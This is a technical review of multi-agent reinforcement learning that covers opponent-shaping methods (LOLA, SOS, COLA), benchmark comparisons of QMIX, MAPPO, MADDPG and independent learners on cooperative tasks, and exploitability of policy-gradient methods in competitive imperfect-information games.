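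Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS has the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead and that, with a small learning rate, it can settle only at fixed points. In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS reached an average loss of 0, while LOLA's was 4/9, as the formula predicts. In 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA had nearly identical losses and mostly learned tit-for-tat. LookAhead, naive learning and two other methods designed for stability mostly defected.

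The guarantee doesn't determine which fixed point the agents will reach, and some give every agent a poor result. Fading out the shaping term too early could leave the agents at one of these, so Letcher and colleagues chose a low threshold, b = 0.1, in the prisoner's dilemma.

### COLA and the assumption of a naive opponent

When two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive and isn't trying to shape it. This mistake seemed a likely cause of their arrogant behaviour. If each agent knew that the other was also trying to shape it, both might push less hard.

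Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested this explanation. They first considered higher-order LOLA, in which a second-order agent assumes a first-order opponent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. If the updates approach a limit as the order rises, then under mild conditions each agent's prediction of the other is correct at that limit. But they don't always approach one. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the nth-order update is

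2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y),

which grows without bound.

COLA (consistent LOLA) avoids this sequence by looking for two update rules, f₁ and f₂, that are correct responses to each other:

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂).

Each rule takes both agents' parameters and outputs a change to one agent's parameters. Willi and colleagues represent the rules with neural networks and train them on randomly chosen pairs of parameters to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. The trained networks then update the agents' policies. COLA needs only second derivatives, whereas higher-order LOLA needs derivatives of increasingly high order. Each agent still assumes that the other uses COLA too, so if the opponent is actually naive, LOLA's prediction is the correct one.

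The theory ruled out the original explanation. In the tandem game with α = 1, the rule f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1) satisfies both consistency equations, yet it changes each rider's force by −4 at x + y = 1, where neither rider should change force. Willi and colleagues also proved that, for any α, no pair of consistent linear rules can preserve more than one of the game's stable fixed points. Two agents can therefore predict each other perfectly and still leave a stable fixed point, because each still has a reason to influence the other.

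Consistency does help with stability at high learning rates. In a simple game with losses xy and −xy, LOLA and SOS move further and further from the equilibrium when α is above 1. The consistent linear rule converges at any α, and faster as α increases. The guarantee for SOS still holds, because it applies only to small learning rates.

The results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma are less clear. With an assumed learning rate of 0.03, every method learned to defect, which fits the earlier calculation that a small assumed rate gives agents too little reason to reciprocate. At a rate of 1, COLA's agents earned close to the best possible total. Their policy resembled a noisy tit-for-tat, although the paper's introduction says that COLA, unlike LOLA, doesn't find tit-for-tat.

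This game is also a weak test of consistency, because the networks solved the equations only approximately. At the rate of 0.03, COLA's consistency error was 0.16, while ordinary LOLA's was 0.002. At a rate of 1, COLA's error was 1.06. This was large compared with its errors in most other games, but far below fourth-order LOLA's 381.

COLA did better in a bargaining game where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject an unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. At a high assumed learning rate, COLA was the only method that consistently reached an even split. At a low rate, every method reached an 8–2 split.

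In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves, the usual version of LOLA and SOS both crashed at high rates. COLA's agents swerved, and so did LOLA agents that calculated their return after the opponent's step exactly instead of using the small-step approximation. Those agents still assumed a naive opponent, so LOLA's crashes in Chicken came from the approximation, not from that assumption.

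## Which algorithm does best when all agents share one reward?

LOLA drops out of this comparison. When teammates share a reward, a robot has no need to influence what its partner learns, because the partner is already learning to raise the same return. If both robots receive the return V, LOLA's update for robot A becomes

∇_A V + η (∇_B V)ᵀ ∇_A∇_B V,

which is the gradient of V + (η/2)|∇_B V|² with respect to A's parameters. The extra term draws A towards policies under which B's learning has a steeper slope to climb. That may change how fast the team learns, but there is no conflict of interest for it to resolve. The term also vanishes wherever B's gradient is zero, so if two ordinary learners settle on a mediocre way of working together, two LOLA learners would stay there too.

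None of the benchmark studies below ran LOLA on team tasks. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) suggests studying opponent shaping, LOLA's approach, in grid games built from payoff tables such as the prisoner's dilemma.

That leaves QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG, with independent Q-learning (IQL) and IPPO as the baselines. MAPPO at least matched QMIX in every StarCraft battle that Yu and colleagues ran, but they were testing their own method. Comparisons by other researchers have more mixed results.

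### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compares nine established algorithms and does not promote a new one. IQL, IPPO and IA2C are independent learners. IA2C is a simpler relative of IPPO that uses each batch of data for only one update. MADDPG, MAPPO, COMA and MAA2C have a central critic, and MAA2C is IA2C with that critic added. VDN and QMIX combine the agents' individual values.

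The 25 tasks came from five families:

- Six matrix games, in which two agents choose from three actions 25 times in a row.
- Four particle-world tasks of the kind used in the MADDPG paper. Where a task needs an opponent, a pretrained policy controls it.
- Five battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the benchmark that also supplied Yu and colleagues' battles.
- Seven foraging tasks on a grid. Agents and food items have levels, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level.
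- Three warehouse tasks, in which robots fetch requested shelves. Each robot sees only the 3×3 cells around it, and the team earns nothing until it completes a delivery.

Rewards are frequent in the first three families, less frequent in foraging and rare in the warehouse.

Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one task per family, with three seeds for each combination of settings, and used the best combination for the whole family. The final runs had five seeds. On-policy methods trained for 40 million steps in StarCraft and the warehouse and 20 million in the particle worlds and foraging, ten times as many as methods with a replay buffer. Papoudakis and colleagues argued that on-policy methods can't reuse old data but aren't slower overall if the simulator is fast.

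The scores below are average returns over the five seeds, taken at the point in training where that average was highest. Higher scores are better. The agents in each team shared their network parameters.

| Task | IQL | IPPO | MADDPG | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles: speaker and listener | −18.36 | −13.10 | −13.56 | −10.68 | −11.56 |
| Particles: spread over landmarks | −132.63 | −133.86 | −141.70 | −133.54 | −126.62 |
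| Particles: chase a prey | 22.18 | 19.44 | 12.50 | 18.52 | 31.18 |
| StarCraft: 3s5z | 16.44 | 13.36 | 12.04 | 20.39 | 19.66 |
| StarCraft: corridor | 15.72 | 17.97 | 5.85 | 17.14 | 16.45 |
| StarCraft: MMM2 | 13.69 | 11.37 | 3.96 | 17.78 | 18.40 |
| Foraging: 8×8 grid, two agents, short sight | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Foraging: 15×15 grid, four agents, five items | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
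| Warehouse: tiny, two robots | 0.28 | 20.22 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 0.14 |
| Warehouse: tiny, four robots | 0.72 | 31.82 | 0.54 | 49.42 | 0.30 |
| Warehouse: small, four robots | 0.14 | 19.78 | 0.18 | 27.00 | 0.06 |

When rewards are frequent, neither QMIX nor MAPPO is clearly better overall. QMIX has a large lead in the chase, but the two are within about two points of each other in all five StarCraft battles. Independent learners can also do well. In the battle 3s_vs_5z, IQL had the highest return of all nine algorithms, 21.15.

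### Why the methods win or fail

The methods' results differ most in the warehouse, where QMIX, VDN, IQL and MADDPG learned almost nothing. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, because QMIX can't learn the agents' individual values if the team's return is nearly always zero. But all four methods also had a tenth of the training data that MAPPO had, so this experiment can't show whether they failed because rewards were rare or because they had too little data.

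The warehouse results also give the clearest support for a central critic. MAPPO barely beat IPPO with two robots, which rarely meet, but with four it won by 55% in the tiny warehouse and 37% in the small one. Papoudakis and colleagues' explanation is that four robots get stuck in the narrow aisles unless they coordinate, and a robot with a 3×3 view can't see a jam forming. Where agents could see everything, as in most of the foraging and particle tasks, a central critic made little difference.

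IPPO did far better than IQL in the warehouse, although both are independent learners. A likely reason is that IQL learns from outdated data in its replay buffer, which matters most when agents have to coordinate closely.

MAPPO's clipped, repeated updates didn't always help. In the 15×15 foraging task with four agents and five items, MAPPO scored 0.70 and the simpler MAA2C scored 0.95. In the small warehouse, MAPPO scored 27.00 and MAA2C scored 10.30.

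MADDPG did poorly even in the particle worlds, where it was first tested. In three of the four tasks there, only COMA did worse. Papoudakis and colleagues blame the biased Gumbel-Softmax gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because even with the best replacement that Tilbury and colleagues tried, MADDPG's return in a warehouse with four robots reached only 4.16, far below what MAPPO achieved in either of the four-robot warehouses here. MADDPG's large critic also has to learn from rare rewards.

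All nine algorithms had the same weakness in the matrix games. In the penalty game, two agents earn 10 for choosing either of two good pairs of actions, k for mixing up the pairs, and 2 for choosing a safe pair. With k = 0, every algorithm found a good pair and earned about 250 over 25 rounds. With k = −25 or lower, every algorithm settled for the safe pair and earned about 50. Against a partner that chooses at random, an action from a good pair earns (k + 10)/3 on average and the safe action earns 2/3, so the safe action looks better whenever k is below −8. This is relative overgeneralisation again, and neither a central critic nor a mixing network overcame it.

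### The same amount of data for everyone

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) were concerned that researchers had been developing methods mainly for StarCraft and simulated football, where much of the skill lies in countering scripted opponents. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they tested algorithms on 21 tasks without opponents: harder versions of foraging, the warehouse and the landmark task, three games in which agents observe images, three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, and two tasks called Pressure Plate, in which agents stand on plates to open doors for their teammates. They gave every algorithm the same number of training steps on each task.

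The comparison covered eleven algorithms with five seeds each, but did not include MADDPG, IQL or IPPO. The settings were library defaults or came from the original papers, and were not tuned extensively. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | QMIX | MAPPO | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: 12×12 grid, two agents | 0.89 | 0.77 | QPLEX, 0.98 |
| Foraging: 30×30 grid, seven agents | 0.06 | 0.57 | MAA2C, 0.71 |
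| Warehouse: tiny, four robots, hard | 0.00 | 17.10 | MAT-DEC, 27.85 |
| Warehouse: small, four robots, hard | 0.01 | 4.14 | HAPPO, 9.69 |
| Landmarks: four agents | −1,278 | −971 | QPLEX, −767 |
| Landmarks: eight agents | −6,414 | −5,926 | MAPPO, −5,926 |
| Cooperative Pong (images) | 199.57 | 13.22 | MAT-DEC, 200.00 |
| Overcooked: cramped room | 0.00 | 280.00 | MAA2C, 286.80 |
| Pressure Plate: six agents | −3,462 | −494 | MAPPO, −494 |

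QMIX still failed on the warehouse tasks when it was trained for 40 million steps, as many as MAPPO. These were harder versions of the tasks, but QMIX's earlier failure is unlikely to have been caused only by too little training data.

Some value decomposition methods, the type QMIX belongs to, can still learn when rewards are rare. QPLEX, a successor to QMIX that can represent a wider range of team values, averaged 11.73 in the tiny four-robot warehouse, though with large differences between runs. CDS, which builds on QPLEX and rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, averaged 27.37. QMIX scored 0.94 in a small foraging task with three agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore reject the claim that value decomposition needs dense rewards. QMIX's own results with rare rewards were mixed. It failed in the warehouse and on the largest foraging grids, but averaged 300 in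 one Overcooked kitchen, where MAPPO averaged 0.30. QMIX's runs in that kitchen varied widely.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also conclude that value decomposition performs worse as teams grow. In the landmark task, QPLEX had the best score with four agents and the worst with eight. In Pressure Plate, increasing the team from four agents to six lowered MAPPO's return from −136 to −494 and QMIX's from −211 to −3,462. The foraging tasks are weaker evidence because the grids grew along with the teams.

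In Cooperative Pong, by contrast, QMIX scored close to the maximum and MAPPO scored near zero. Training on the image tasks lasted only 5 million steps, which may have favoured methods that reuse their data, but nobody checked whether MAPPO would catch up with longer training.

The main finding is that EOI, EMC and MASER, which each add an exploration scheme to a standard algorithm, did worse than the standard methods on most tasks in this benchmark. All three had achieved leading results in StarCraft or football. EOI, which builds on MAA2C, scored 0.04 on the 30×30 foraging grid, where plain MAA2C scored 0.71. EMC, which builds on QPLEX, scored 0.00 in the tiny four-robot warehouse. EMC and MASER use learned Q-values to decide what to explore, and Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that these values are misleading when agents almost never receive a reward. Settings chosen for other benchmarks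 may also have hurt these methods' performance. EMC was also slow, taking 19 days on average for a warehouse task, compared with 12 hours for MAPPO and 46 hours for QMIX.

### StarCraft with random teams

A more basic problem with the StarCraft benchmark is that agents can do well in some of its battles without reacting to what happens. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only their own identity number and the time step, so they could learn a fixed sequence of actions but couldn't react to anything. When trained with MAPPO, these agents did as well as normal agents in several battles, including 3s5z. QMIX agents with the same restriction also did well in MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, two of the harder battles in the MAPPO section. The restricted agents failed completely in only four battles: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

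Blind agents can succeed because the original battles always start with the same units in the same places. SMACv2, the revised benchmark, draws each team's unit types at random, randomises the starting positions, and replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with ones based on each unit's own ranges. Blind agents couldn't learn a good policy in any of the new battles.

The ranking also changed, with QMIX generally ahead of MAPPO after 10 million steps in tests with three seeds. QMIX had a large lead in two battles, one with 20 units on each side. In the others, the final win rates were similar but QMIX learned faster. MAPPO was still improving in several battles when training stopped. IPPO performed almost identically to MAPPO, so the central critic again added little.

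Randomness may not be the only reason for the change. Ellis and colleagues took their QMIX code from a project that had improved its implementation, and three of them (Samvelyan, Foerster and Whiteson) had helped invent QMIX. Tao and colleagues point out that SMACv2 keeps the original reward design, under which the payoffs are nearly monotonic. Their method, which avoids QMIX's monotonicity constraint, had about the same win rates as QMIX on SMACv2.

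Ellis and colleagues also built a version in which hidden information matters more. Only the first agent to spot an enemy can ever see it, so teammates must infer from that agent's behaviour which enemy to attack. QMIX and MAPPO both did much worse under this rule than when every agent could see every enemy in range, though QMIX generally lost less.

More recent results on SMACv2 conflict on whether QMIX or MAPPO does better. In *protoss_5_vs_5*, a battle between random teams of five, *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports win rates of 26.0% for QMIX and 17.7% for MAPPO after about 3 million steps, with three seeds. For a battle of the same kind, *MAGIC* (2026) reports 36.8% for QMIX and 47.5% for MAPPO at the end of training, with five seeds. MAPPO also had the better average over all of training in *MAGIC*, which makes it less likely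 that the results differ simply because QMIX learns faster and MAPPO finishes higher.

### Continuous actions and faster simulators

MADDPG looks much better when actions are continuous rather than chosen from a list. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) tested nine algorithms on three simulated robot tasks with continuous actions: navigation, sampling and balancing. MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC (a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic) had the best overall results. Bettini and colleagues credit these algorithms' central critics, since the versions with local critics did worse.

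QMIX, VDN and IQL had to train on versions of the tasks with a few discrete actions, and they performed worse, which may be partly due to the coarser controls. The study used three seeds per algorithm, and its three tasks are too few to show that MADDPG is a good choice for robots in general. *VMAS* (2022), which introduced the simulator used in this study, reports that both MAPPO and IPPO with shared parameters failed one of the four scenarios tested.

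Rutherford and colleagues compared PPO methods with Q-learning methods on nine StarCraft-like battles, five Overcooked kitchens and two particle-world tasks, and the PPO methods did clearly better overall. Rewriting the environments to run on graphics processors let them use ten seeds per task. The result compares families of methods, not just MAPPO and QMIX, because IPPO represented PPO in Overcooked and QMIX represented Q-learning only in the battles. Four of the researchers had helped to invent QMIX, so they had no obvious reason to favour PPO.

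PPO was also faster on this hardware, taking 10 minutes for one run in the battles, while Q-learning took 60 because it has to store and sample a large replay buffer. In the same battles, MAPPO significantly outperformed IPPO, unlike in SMACv2. The simplified battles have different dynamics and opponents, so the benefit of a central critic can change even between similar versions of a game.

### Which methods lead in 2026

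MAPPO has the best overall record of the four algorithms on team tasks, but IPPO often equals it and sometimes wins. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) compared MAPPO, IPPO, QMIX and IQL in eight simulated battles with five seeds. MAPPO and IPPO did well in most of the battles, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three. MAPPO's central critic estimated returns much more accurately in battles where enemies start out of sight, but it had little or no advantage where each agent could see what it needed.

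MAPPO can also fail to explore. In one of Lee, Oh and Lee's tasks, agents within the enemy's range keep losing reward until they land a hit. MAPPO achieved a meaningful win rate on this task only when agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, trained IPPO and MAPPO on the warehouse task for 40 million steps with five seeds. In the small warehouse with four robots, IPPO averaged 2.708 deliveries per episode and MAPPO averaged 0.120. Papoudakis and colleagues had found MAPPO ahead in the same kind of warehouse, with much higher returns for both methods. Both studies were careful and tested nearly the same problem, so neither result settles which method is better there.

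Cardei and colleagues also show that methods with nearly equal returns can differ in how well their agents coordinate. MAPPO's robots almost never got in each other's way, but only because they did so little. In a foraging task with two agents, MAPPO scored 0.984 and IQL 0.994, yet IQL's agents made 65% fewer failed attempts to pick up food. In a third environment, where agents choose which jobs to do, 121 pairs of methods had returns that differed by 1% or less. In 38 of these pairs, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's by choosing the same job as a teammate.

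Papers introducing newer methods report higher scores than both QMIX and MAPPO. In *MAGIC*, the average win rate over six StarCraft battles was 64.8% for QMIX, 73.3% for MAPPO and 86.0% for the paper's own method. *GRASP* (2026) reports 96.7% for its new method on the StarCraft map MMM2, against 71.7% for MAPPO and 50.9% for HAPPO. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MAPPO as slow and erratic on three StarCraft maps compared with its own method. All three comparisons come from the new methods' inventors and rely mainly on StarCraft, so they may have the same problem that Papadopoulos and colleagues found with earlier StarCraft leaders. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' broader benchmark, the most consistent methods were QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS.

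### Matching the method to the task

The table lists evidence that a feature of the task favours a particular method. A blank means these studies give no such evidence, not that the method fails.

Partial observation doesn't always make a task much harder, because what the agents see at each moment can be enough. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) trained MAPPO and IPPO agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, and memory improved the return in only 43% of them. The table therefore uses cases where the hidden information is known or likely to matter.

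| Task feature | QMIX | MAPPO | MADDPG | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Ahead of MAPPO in one Overcooked kitchen, with widely varying runs (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Best in all three warehouses (Papoudakis and colleagues); far ahead of QMIX there with equal data (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | | IPPO far ahead of MAPPO in one warehouse (Cardei and colleagues) |
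| Many agents | Well ahead of MAPPO in a battle of 20 against 20 (Ellis and colleagues) | Ahead of QMIX with eight agents in the landmark task and six in Pressure Plate (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | | |
| Continuous actions | | Among the best three of nine in robot control (Bettini and colleagues) | Among the best three of nine in robot control (Bettini and colleagues) | |
| Partial observation | Smaller loss than MAPPO when only one agent sees each enemy (Ellis and colleagues) | Ahead of IPPO in warehouses with four robots (Papoudakis and colleagues); better value estimates when enemies start hidden (Lee, Oh and Lee) | | |
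| Simultaneous action, no penalty for failed attempts | 1.00 against MAPPO's 0.85 on a small foraging grid (Papoudakis and colleagues) | 0.57 against QMIX's 0.06 on a large foraging grid (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | | IQL scored 1.00 on the same small grid as QMIX (Papoudakis and colleagues) |
| Simultaneous action, heavy penalty for a mismatch | | | | |

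## What happens when the agents are opponents?

The StarCraft results in the last section came from battles against a scripted enemy. An enemy whose policy never changes is part of the environment, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out for two-player games in *Approximate Exploitability*. A single player facing such an enemy has an ordinary single-agent problem, and a group of players has a team problem with a shared reward. MAPPO's high win rates in StarCraft show how well it coordinates a team against one particular program, but not how many weaknesses a learning enemy could find in that team.

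QMIX can train a team against a scripted opponent. It can also train two opposing teams if each has its own reward and mixing network, although each team then faces an opponent that keeps changing. It can't train both sides as one team, because their rewards add up to zero. With one player on each side, there are no teammates' values to mix, so QMIX is effectively ordinary Q-learning. Lee and colleagues compared algorithms on Pong but used QMIX only in their cooperative tests.

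Another weakness of QMIX in contests is that, after training, its agents always take the action with the highest value. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses every round once the opponent notices. MADDPG has the same problem when actions are continuous, because its actors output a single action for each observation.

### Winning in circles

In *self-play*, an agent trains against itself or recent versions of itself. Its return can stay flat while both sides improve, but it can also rise without real progress. Suppose an opponent favours rock, so the player learns to play paper. The opponent then switches to scissors, the player to rock, the opponent to paper, and so on. Each change raises the reward of whoever makes it, yet after six changes the player is back to paper and the opponent to rock.

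Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when self-play does lead to progress. They call a game *transitive* if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of a match is the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In such a game, an agent that beats its predecessor also does better against everyone else. In a *cyclic* game, an agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. Their example is the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and v's score against w is

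φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Suppose each agent is a point in a disc of radius 1, and the first agent is (1, 0). The best response to it is (0, −1), which scores 1 against it. The best response to (0, −1) is (−1, 0), and the best response to that is (0, 1). The best response to (0, 1) is the first agent again, so the sequence repeats, with each agent beating the one before it by the largest possible margin. The agent at the centre, (0, 0), ties with every agent, but the sequence never reaches it.

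Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. In their experiments on two strongly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, training each new agent against an equilibrium mixture of earlier agents worked much better than self-play.

Head-to-head matches can make an agent look much harder to exploit than it is, even when there is no obvious cycle. Timbers and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a simple actor-critic method, in Leduc, a very small version of poker. The A2C agent lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent. A best-responding opponent would have won about 2.39 per game from it, slightly more than the 2.37 it would have won from a player who acts at random.

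Exploitability measures this worst case, but not how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness.

### Two learners that chase each other

A simple game shows why ordinary gradient learning can circle an equilibrium. Player A chooses a number x and player B chooses a number y. A receives xy and B receives −xy. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, neither player can gain by changing only their own number.

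A's gradient is y and B's is −x. If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. The players spiral outwards. If they start at a distance of 1, they are at 1.64 after 100 steps, even though each player always moves in the direction that raises its own payoff.

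Now let both players use LOLA and assume that the other learns at rate η. The shaping term is −ηx for A and −ηy for B. With η = 1, the update becomes

x′ = 0.9x + 0.1y and y′ = 0.9y − 0.1x.

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.82, and so the distance by about 0.906. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.00005. It shrinks because a large x gives B a strong incentive to move y against A, and LOLA accounts for this by pulling x back towards zero, where B has nothing to exploit.

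In this example, each player assumes that the other learns ten times as fast as it really does. With the accurate value, η = 0.1, the factor is 0.995, so the players still converge, but much more slowly. For a step size δ, the factor is

√((1 − δη)² + δ²).

If δ and η both equal α, this exceeds 1 when α is above 1, which agrees with the divergence Willi and colleagues found when they compared LOLA with COLA.

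However, we can't tell from this game whether shaping is necessary. LookAhead, an older method that predicts the opponent's next step but isn't designed to influence it, adds exactly the same correction here. The two corrections match in every two-player zero-sum game because one player's return is the negative of the other's. LOLA's advantage over LookAhead in the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't extend to these games.

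### LOLA in matching pennies

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on *iterated matching pennies*. In each round, both players show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. As in their prisoner's dilemma tests, the agents remembered the previous round, and each pairing had 50 training runs.

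| Both agents | Gradients | Equilibrium play | Average return per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA | Exact | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| Naive | Estimated | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA | Estimated | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

The average return is zero in every row, so it doesn't show whether a pair is at equilibrium or far from it. The naive learners with exact gradients ended up with nearly deterministic strategies, which are easy to exploit, and their returns varied widely. LOLA agents settled close to random play.

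In a matching pennies tournament against several older algorithms, including Q-learning, LOLA finished near the middle, although it had won the prisoner's dilemma tournament. A player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability averages zero against any opponent, even a weak one. An algorithm that exploits the weak players in the pool can therefore finish above that player and still be easy to beat, so LOLA's rank isn't necessarily a failure.

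### Do plain policy gradients fail when information is hidden?

Many researchers believed ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO would fail in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Good play in these games usually has to be unpredictable, and gradient learners can cycle, as they do in the xy game. Researchers therefore built more elaborate algorithms based on game theory. Some train best responses to a mixture of earlier policies, and others reduce the player's regret at each decision.

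Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that PPO had done badly mainly because it was poorly tuned. To test this, they wrote code that computes exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million *information states*, meaning situations that a player can tell apart. Leduc poker, which had been a common test, has 936 information states.

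Four of the games are versions of Tic-Tac-Toe and the connection game Hex on 3×3 boards, with the opponent's moves hidden. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, a player who tries an occupied cell must try another. In the "abrupt" versions, the player loses the turn instead. The fifth game is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the combined dice of both sides but see only their own.

Rudolph and colleagues compared three general policy gradient methods with four algorithms designed for such games. The general methods were PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD, which penalizes moving too far from a reference policy. They first tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game with three seeds per setting, for 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for another 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

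PPO, PPG and MMD had about the same exploitability, and it was the lowest overall. Two of the specialised algorithms, NFSP and R-NaD, matched them in some cases but usually did worse. The other two, PSRO and ESCHER, were mostly far behind. An exploitability of 1 means that a best-responding opponent wins every game, and PSRO's median across the 50 settings was at least 0.98 in all four board games. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues measured MMD's approximate exploitability at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

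The most useful practical finding is that the best average results came with a larger *entropy bonus*, a term that rewards a policy for staying random, than is usual for PPO. The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 for PPO. A low value is often fine for a single agent, which can settle on one best action, but against an opponent who learns, it lets the policy become predictable. Earlier researchers could easily have tuned PPO without trying a high enough value.

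Rudolph and colleagues say their results support their hypothesis but don't establish it. They tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, and longer training might help the specialised methods. Four of the games are also quite similar, and in Dark Hex the first player has a fixed strategy that always wins, so that player doesn't need to be unpredictable. Still, the study is strong evidence against dismissing PPO for these games. It tested PPO in self-play with one model for both players, and didn't test MAPPO, MADDPG, QMIX or LOLA.

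### A weakness in MAPPO's advantage estimate

Fan and Farina (2026) measured the exploitability of MAPPO and IPPO in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They traced a weakness in both to PPO's advantage estimate. This estimate adds the critic's errors at later steps, weighted by γ and λ, to its current error δ_t.

Suppose A plays heads in matching pennies, and B then chooses at random without seeing the coin. A's choice has a true advantage of 0, because heads and tails are equally good. A perfect critic's estimate is 0 before and after A's move, so the TD error δ_t is 0. B's choice then gives A a payoff of +1 or −1, so the next TD error is +1 or −1. With λ = γ = 1, A's estimated advantage is also +1 or −1, purely because of B's random choice.

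The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy even with a perfect critic. In most single-agent tasks, the noise fades as the policy settles on the best actions. In a game with hidden information, players at equilibrium often have to keep acting at random, so the noise remains.

Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, keeps PPO's clipped update but uses a central critic that takes the action as input. Once B has chosen, this critic predicts the payoff of +1 or −1, so the later error and A's estimated advantage are both 0. An inaccurate critic would add its own errors.

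Fan and Farina tested the methods on three of Rudolph and colleagues' games with five seeds. When all the methods used the same settings, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% below that of every other method. But the methods need different amounts of regularisation, here a penalty for moving away from uniformly random play, so the table gives each method's exploitability at the best of the four regularisation strengths tested.

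| Game | IPPO | MAPPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.089 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.099 |

By these figures, VRPO beats the best alternative by about 9%, 14% and 3%. MAPPO clearly beats IPPO only in Abrupt Dark Hex and loses to it in Liar's Dice, so a central critic has no consistent benefit here either. An exploitability of 0.1 indicates decent but far from perfect play. In a game without draws, it means that a best-responding opponent wins 55% of the time. Rudolph and colleagues report that a solver working through the whole game reached an exploitability of about 0.001 in Abrupt Dark Hex.

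Another of Fan and Farina's experiments supports their diagnosis more directly. They set λ to 0, which removes the later errors from the estimate. Compared with the usual 0.95, this lowered MAPPO's exploitability in all three games (from 0.117 to 0.104 in Liar's Dice, for example) but raised IPPO's in all three (from 0.120 to 0.220 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe). A likely reason is that the estimate then depends entirely on the critic, and IPPO's critic doesn't receive the hidden information. The central critic may therefore help most when the advantage estimate relies heavily on it.

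In larger games, Fan and Farina had to rely on matches to evaluate VRPO. It beat PerfectDou, an agent trained with MAPPO, by an average of 0.152 points per game at the three-player card game Dou Dizhu. In two-player no-limit poker, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands, which they don't regard as a decisive win. These matches show that VRPO works in large games, but another opponent might still beat it easily.

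### Older tests on Pong and predator-prey

In 2021, Lee and colleagues ran one of the still few tests that include both MADDPG and MAPPO in a competitive game. For the Pong matches, they trained each algorithm for 1.2 million steps with five seeds. DRON, a form of Q-learning that models its opponent, won most often, closely followed by independent DQN. Only those two won more than half their games, ahead of independent PPO, MADDPG and MAPPO.

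Lee and colleagues suggest that a central critic adds little in Pong because both players see everything, and a player can do well just by following the ball. But the comparison also favoured DQN and DRON, which had three standard improvements to Q-learning. Nobody tuned any of the algorithms, and the short training probably suited methods that reuse old data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a well-tuned PPO or MAPPO could play.

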